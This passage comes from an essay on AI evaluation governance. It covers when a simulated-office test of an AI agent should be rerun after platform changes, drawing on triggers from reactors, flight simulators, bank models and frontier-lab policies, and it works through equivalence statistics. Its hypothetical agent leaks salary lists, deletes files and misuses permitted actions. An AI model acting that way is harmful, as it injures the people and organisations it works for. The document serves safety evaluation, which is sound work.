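OpenAI notes that advances in reasoning sometimes let it improve a model without a major new training run. This is a good argument against using training compute as the only trigger for re-evaluation, since such an improvement could add dangerous abilities without setting it off.

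Critics reply that flexible rules are hard to enforce. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, describes flexibility as the policy's basic design principle and argues that the rewrite broke promises on which people had based important decisions. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic employees had presented the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises a similar objection to the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, arguing that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it generally doesn't state how much assurance safeguards must provide.

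In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research group, takes a position between the two. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments a company won't keep, and it values the new reports, but it points out that they still rely largely on the company's own account. It also worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The fixed triggers in this dispute concern the model, and the case for flexibility is weaker for the test platform. If Anthropic's most accurate tests change often, its scores are harder to compare over time, so a record of those changes matters more. A rule could require developers to disclose each change and measure its effect without tying them to any particular test. But it would add work whenever a team improved a test and could discourage small improvements, so it would need to exempt trivial changes.

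Without such a rule, a developer that finds a scoring bug and judges it immaterial may not have to tell the public. The EU code requires signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and explain them to the AI Office on request, but the AI Office has to know enough about the tests to ask.

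## The cases compared, and a worked set of triggers

The nine cases differ most in who decides that a change matters, and in what that person then has to do.

| Case | What people record | What sets off a recheck | Who decides | What they have to redo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving and robot simulators in research | Simulator version; in Gym, a number in the task's name | A change that maintainers know could affect results | Maintainers and researchers | Nothing by rule |
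| Reactor cooling calculations | Each change or error, with its estimated effect | Effects above 50 °F in total, ignoring signs, or a corrected result outside a limit | The company estimates the effect; the NRC set the threshold | The full calculation, or another remedy |
| Flight simulators | Reference tests, airplane data, configuration | Fixed dates, modifications, new airplane data, relocation, long disuse | The sponsor reports; the FAA rules on the simulator | The affected tests, or the whole guide after a year out of service |
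| Diabetes simulator | A confidential file at the FDA | No public trigger | The FDA and the developer | Nothing that the public record shows |
| EU approval of automated vehicles | Every toolchain release that produced approval data | No set size of change | The manufacturer, subject to audit | Left open; the manufacturer may carry over old results |
| METR's time horizons | A version label and a dated list of changes | METR's own decision | METR | Nothing by rule; METR ran five models on both platforms |
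| Agent task collections | A version number for each task | A change that could affect results | Maintainers | In Terminal-Bench, new runs, new scoring or nothing, depending on which part of the number rose |
| AI models as simulators | Model name, date and settings | A retirement notice | The provider sets the date; the evaluator chooses whether to compare | Nothing by rule |
| EU code of practice | A Model Report and a description of the tests | A materially undermined case for release; six months for the most capable models | The company, answering to the AI Office | The affected parts of the assessment |

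Regulators wrote the firmest triggers, which cover reactors and flight simulators. In most other rows, whoever decides whether a change matters also pays for the retest and may lose a favorable result. METR's voluntary comparison shows that this arrangement can work, but outsiders cannot require such a comparison.

### Six kinds of trigger

The triggers fall into six kinds, and each can miss problems that another would catch.

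| Kind | What sets it off | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described change | Someone changes an item on a list | A sponsor modifies a flight simulator | Changes that nobody reports, such as a provider's |
| Measured effect | A comparison shows a shift beyond a limit | One error moves a reactor's peak temperature by more than 50 °F | Effects in situations outside the comparison |
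| Accumulated effect | Small shifts add up to more than a limit | Several errors add up to more than 50 °F | Shifts that nobody measured |
| Elapsed time | A date arrives | Quarterly inspections of a flight simulator | Faults that arise between two dates |
| Incident | Harm, a near miss or a discovered fault | A serious incident under the EU code | Faults that haven't yet shown themselves |
| Loss of a component | Part of the platform is about to disappear | A provider retires the model that acts as judge | Losses without enough notice |

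For example, a researcher who watched only for described changes would have missed the MuJoCo fault, and the aging-fuel error went uncounted for years under a rule based on measured effects.

Dates are a crude way to keep up with a changing office. An evaluator can also watch the office directly, for instance by counting the staff messages that go through a program the simulator lacks. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that this kind of monitoring has limits, since usage can shift a lot without altering any test verdict, and a change that does alter one may not show up in an overall measure.

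Whoever writes a trigger should also decide what happens to the old result until the recheck is finished. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in their templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, distinguish *undercutting* reasons, which weaken the support for a claim, from *rebutting* reasons, which are evidence that the claim is false. A new simulator release undercuts the company's unsafe rate, but the rate may still be right, so the company can keep using it for a while with a warning attached. If the agent repeatedly leaks salary lists in the real office in situations it always handled safely in simulation, those leaks rebut the claim, and the company should stop relying on the rate immediately.

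EU bank regulators sort model changes into tiers, largely by measured effect. A bank may use its own model to estimate the risk of its loans. The estimate determines how much capital the bank must hold, so a lower estimate saves the bank money. The European Banking Authority's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) requires a supervisor's approval before a model change that lowers the banking group's total risk-weighted exposures (its loans and other credit, weighted by risk) by at least 1.5 percent, or lowers those the model covers by at least 15 percent. A drop of at least 5 percent in the exposures the model covers requires two months' notice, and the bank reports most smaller changes afterward, at least once a year. Some fundamental changes, such as replacing a simple linear model with a neural network, need approval whatever their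 effect. For changes to a model, only decreases count toward the thresholds. The 1.5 and 15 percent figures are already in the existing regulation, according to the text at Better Regulation. The authority sent its proposal to the European Commission on March 30, 2026, and the Commission doesn't appear to have adopted it yet.

### An illustrative scheme for the simulated office

The following example scheme uses all six kinds of trigger, with numbers chosen to suit an invented company. The company has replaced its agent since the first test, and the new agent acts unsafely in 4 percent of the runs that reach the hazard. The company has decided to take the agent off unsupervised work if that rate exceeds 8 percent.

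The evaluator sets an equivalence margin of 3 percentage points. An agent that scores 4 percent on one platform could then score almost 7 percent on the other and still be below the company's limit. For an agent that scores 6 percent, the same margin would be too wide because it would extend to 9 percent, which is above the limit. The evaluator could instead set the margin at three quarters of the distance between the agent's rate and the limit, which gives 3 points at a rate of 4 percent and 1.5 points at 6 percent. Unlike the reactor rule's fixed 50 °F, this margin shrinks as the rate approaches the limit. But halving the margin requires at least four times as many runs.

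| Kind | Trigger | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Described change (platform) | A version, hash or setting in the configuration record changes | Runs the scripted checks the same day; rescores stored transcripts if only the scoring changed, and otherwise starts a bridging study |
| Described change (use) | The agent gets a new duty, or people stop approving its actions | Adds the missing tasks and real-office comparisons before the new use begins |
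| Measured effect | The 95 percent interval for the platform's effect extends beyond ±3 points | Stops comparing old figures with new ones, then adds runs or sets a new baseline |
| Accumulated effect | Shifts since the last baseline add up to more than 3 points, ignoring signs | Compares the current platform directly with the baseline, and both with the real office |
| Elapsed time | A week passes; a year passes | Runs the scripted checks every week and repeats the real-office comparison every year |
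| Incident | The agent does harm that simulated runs never showed, or someone finds a fault in the scoring or containment | Suspends the affected figures and tries to reproduce the event in the simulator |
| Loss of a component | A provider announces a retirement, or a license is about to expire | Finishes a bridging study before the last day |

To set a new baseline, the evaluator runs the whole test on the current platform and validates it against the real office. The evaluator then measures later shifts from that baseline.

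Someone outside the team that builds the agent should apply the table. Two rules in the bank proposal are worth copying. A bank that is unsure how to classify a change must choose the stricter tier, and it generally can't split one change into several smaller ones to stay under a threshold. The proposal also counts different simultaneous modifications as one change, which lets opposite effects offset each other. The evaluator should measure such modifications separately instead.

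### Are the two platforms equivalent?

Suppose the evaluator installs a new release of the simulated office and tests the same agent on both releases. Of 200 runs that reach the hazard on the old platform, 8 are unsafe (4 percent). On the new platform, 10 of 200 are unsafe (5 percent). The usual approximate 95 percent interval for the difference is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

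where p₁ and p₂ are the unsafe rates on the old and new platforms, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. With these figures,

0.01 ± 1.96 × √( 0.04 × 0.96/200 + 0.05 × 0.95/200 ) ≈ 0.01 ± 0.041

The update may therefore have lowered the measured rate by up to 3.1 points or raised it by up to 5.1. The table shows the result if the rates stay at 4 and 5 percent while the number of runs increases.

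| Independent runs on each platform | 95% interval for the difference | Entirely within ±3 points? |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −3.1 to +5.1 points | No |
| 2,000 | −0.3 to +2.3 points | Yes |
| 10,000 | +0.4 to +1.6 points | Yes |

With 200 runs, the difference isn't statistically significant, but the platforms fail the equivalence test. With 10,000 runs, it is significant but too small to matter by the standard the evaluator chose in advance.

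At these rates, the interval just fits inside the margin with about 830 runs on each platform. But if the true difference is 1 point, the measured difference will be larger about half the time, and a study of that size will then fail to show equivalence. About 1,700 runs on each platform give an 80 percent chance of showing it. Since a third of office runs never reach the hazard, getting 2,000 that do takes about 3,000 runs per platform.

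The formula also assumes that all the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one task tend to turn out alike. Suppose each platform's 2,000 runs come from 200 tasks, with ten runs of each. If the two platforms used different tasks, the variance of the difference would grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. If ρ is 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the 2,000 runs contain about as much information as 710 independent ones. The interval widens to between −1.1 and +3.1 points, and the evaluator can no longer claim equivalence. If ρ is 1, every repeat of a task gives the same verdict, and 2,000 runs are worth no more than 200.

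Running the same tasks on both platforms, as METR did, is a better design. The evaluator calculates the difference in unsafe rate for each task, takes the average d, and uses the interval

d ± 1.96 × s/√k

where s is the standard deviation of the differences between tasks and k is the number of tasks. If d is 1 point, s is 12 points and k is 200, the interval runs from −0.7 to +2.7 points and the platforms pass. More repeats of each task reduce only the part of s that comes from chance. If the new release really makes some tasks riskier and others safer, the evaluator needs more tasks.

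Even a very narrow interval describes only the difference between the two platforms. If the simulated colleagues give up too easily on both, more runs will make the result more precise but still wrong. Lambertenghi and colleagues make this point about driving tests. Repetition reduces sampling error but not modeling error, and tests that share a modeling error aren't independent evidence.

They also advise testers to count separately the cases that pass in simulation but fail in reality, which create false confidence, and the cases that fail only in simulation, which waste effort. The office evaluator could make these counts using the recordings from the real office, to find out which release matches reality more closely.

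### Adding up the shifts

Suppose the office platform gets three updates in a year. A new harness raises the unsafe rate by 1.5 points, a corrected judge lowers it by 1.2, and a new simulated chat program raises it by 0.8. With 2,000 independent runs on each platform, each update would pass the 3-point test. Under the reactor rule's method of counting,

|+1.5| + |−1.2| + |+0.8| = 3.5 points

The total exceeds 3 points, so the evaluator has to compare the current platform with the baseline. The net shift is only +1.1 points, and a direct comparison may well show that the two are equivalent overall. The evaluator should still break the results down by type of harm, because the total is three times the net shift. For example, the new harness may have led to more deleted files while the new judge misses more leaked passwords.

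Noisy measurements can use up the 3-point allowance even when updates have no effect. Two sets of 2,000 runs at a true rate of 4 percent will differ by about half a point on average. Because the rule ignores the signs of the shifts, these chance differences never cancel, and about six harmless updates would use up the allowance. With 200 runs per platform, the average chance difference is about 1.6 points, so two harmless updates would be enough. The evaluator should either use large studies or accept that the total will sometimes lead to an unnecessary comparison. The evaluator should not subtract the expected noise from each shift, because that would also hide small real effects.

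### Full or targeted revalidation

A full revalidation of the office would mean running all 300 tasks on both platforms, having people grade new transcripts and repeating the month-long comparison with the real office. A targeted revalidation covers only what the change could have affected. For an update that changes only the file-sharing program, it might cover just the 30 tasks that use that program.

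Targeting saves work and can also make a test more sensitive. Suppose the update raises the unsafe rate in those 30 tasks from 4 to 24 percent. The average across all 300 tasks rises by only 2 points, which is less than the margin, but an evaluator who looked at the 30 tasks separately would see a 20-point rise.

But somebody has to predict which tasks the change can affect, and that prediction may be wrong. Adding a random sample of the other tasks gives some protection. If the update unexpectedly affects 14 of the remaining 270 tasks, a random sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 97 percent of the time. The evaluator still has to notice that that task's results have changed.

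*Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) measures the trade-off between saving simulation time and missing failures when driver-assistance software is updated. (CPSs, or cyber-physical systems, are machines controlled by software.) The full suite of 224 test cases takes 59 hours to simulate. A method called CRISP first reruns the cases that previously came closest to violating a requirement, because these are the most likely to fail after an update, and it can skip the rest. For updates to adaptive cruise control, cautious settings saved time and still caught every failure. For updates to lane keeping, CRISP also saved time but missed more failures. An evaluator should test a selection method on past updates of the same kind before relying on it. The study only covers updates to the vehicle's software. A change to the simulator could alter which cases are close to failing, so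 the old ranking might be a poor guide.

Another method starts from the safety argument. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) marks each claim, piece of evidence and step of reasoning as reusable or in need of a recheck. An engineer first inspects the reasoning that divides a claim into smaller ones, then the evidence beneath it. In the office, the company might argue that its agent is safe because it handles files, issues and messages safely. Once the agent also approves invoices, that reasoning is incomplete, and rechecking the file tests won't fix it.

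For robots and other physical AI systems, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends analyzing the impact of every safety-relevant change. A minor change may need only targeted tests, while a change to the robot's body, its physical authority or the hazards it faces may require a new evaluation of the whole system. A better average benchmark score isn't enough to justify releasing an update, because it can hide a jump like the one in the file-sharing tasks.

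Some changes may need no new tests because the system's design limits their effects. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) concerns AI systems that choose how to analyze data. If the validation covers every path the AI may take, a developer can replace the model or edit its prompt without new simulations, because the AI can still choose only from those paths. The office has few such guarantees. For example, if the harness blocks payments, a new agent can't make one either. But the 4 percent rate depends on how often the agent misuses actions it is allowed to take, and a new model may misuse them more often.

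Lambertenghi and colleagues, who mapped 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests, call for better *change-impact methods* to identify which evidence still applies after a change and which claims need new measurements in both simulation and reality. They also propose an experiment in which researchers would deliberately change a driving system, a simulator or a sensor, then carry out both a full and a targeted revalidation. The researchers would count the physical tests that the targeted revalidation saved and the important changes in verdict that it missed. Until such work is done, evaluators have to decide what to revalidate using judgment and scattered results like those for cruise control and lane keeping. Repeating earlier studies to get more evidence would be difficult, because 188 of the 235 report no public code, data or other material.

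A third option is to keep the old evidence but give it less weight. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, work this out for an automated car that drove through a city in winter and will now drive there in summer, with the same software. They want to know how confident an assessor can be that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. Their example assumes the following:

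- Before seeing any test results, the assessor is 80 percent confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios.
- The assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In support, adverse conditions make up 9 percent of summer scenarios and 14 percent of winter ones.
- The car has had no failures in either season.

Many probability distributions fit these assumptions, and the framework uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, that confidence is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9 percent. In this example, the 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, so each old winter scenario counts roughly an eighth as much as a new summer one.

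That exchange rate holds only for these assumptions, and most of the final confidence comes from the initial 80 percent. The weather figures make it plausible that summer is safer, but the assessor still has to choose the 90 percent. More winter driving also adds less and less confidence, because the assumptions limit how much it can add in total.

An office evaluator can't use the exchange rate directly, because the example requires a record without failures and the agent has already acted unsafely in some runs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself, such as software updates, for future work, and their framework doesn't address a change of simulator. The assumption that the new setting is no worse than the old would be especially hard to defend for a new simulator, because the bridging study is run to find out whether that is true. Their approach fits better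 when the same agent moves to a second office with fewer outside visitors and less confidential material.

### Freezing or updating the platform

An evaluator who never changes the platform can compare each new agent with all the earlier ones, which helps show whether agents are becoming safer. But known faults then affect every result, and the simulated office grows less like the real one. A developer who had kept the 2008 diabetes simulator for comparability would have continued to miss about half of the low-glucose episodes.

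Some faults matter less than others on a frozen platform. If the judge overlooks one leak in ten regardless of the agent, the measured leak rates are too low but the ranking of the agents is still right. If the judge mostly overlooks leaks by agents that write polite explanations, the ranking may be wrong too, and the frozen platform no longer provides the comparison that justified keeping it. If a known fault makes agents look safer than they are, the company shouldn't use the uncorrected figure to decide whether an agent can work unsupervised, even if the figure is useful for showing a trend.

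Updating a simulator also has risks. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that an update can make some conditions more realistic while changing how closely others match reality. A newer version may therefore be better for the tasks its developers had in mind but worse for the ones the evaluator needs.

Frequent updates also take more runs to measure. If the agent and the hosted models stay the same, the runs on each release can serve as the baseline for the next. Twelve monthly updates would then require 13 sets of 3,000 runs, or 39,000 a year, while two half-yearly updates would require three sets, or 9,000. The evaluator could therefore hold routine improvements for two releases a year and correct serious faults immediately. Separating the effects of changes released together takes another 3,000 runs for each intermediate step.

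Another solution is to keep a frozen copy for trends and use an updated platform for decisions, but running two versions for long is a burden. Under the old approval process of the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, a bank could have to run its old and new risk models in parallel for a long time, according to Ekonomim's *ECB, bankaların iç risk modeli değişikliklerini daha hızlı onaylayacak*. Of the ECB's 74 on-site model inspections in the previous year, 90 percent followed a bank's request for approval of a model or a material change. The EBA says that such requests left supervisors less time to investigate problems they had found themselves, and delayed improvements to the models. An evaluator whose triggers are too sensitive could likewise spend most of the year checking harmless updates.

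Under rules announced for October 1, 2026, banks can start using a material change soon after applying, Ekonomim reports. If the new model calculates a lower risk, the ECB limits the capital savings until it finishes its on-site assessment. The office evaluator could adopt a similar rule by switching to a corrected platform immediately and reporting the higher of the two unsafe rates until the bridging study is complete. After the first 200 runs on each platform, the company would have to use the higher rate, 5 percent, even if the evaluator suspects that the new release is too harsh.
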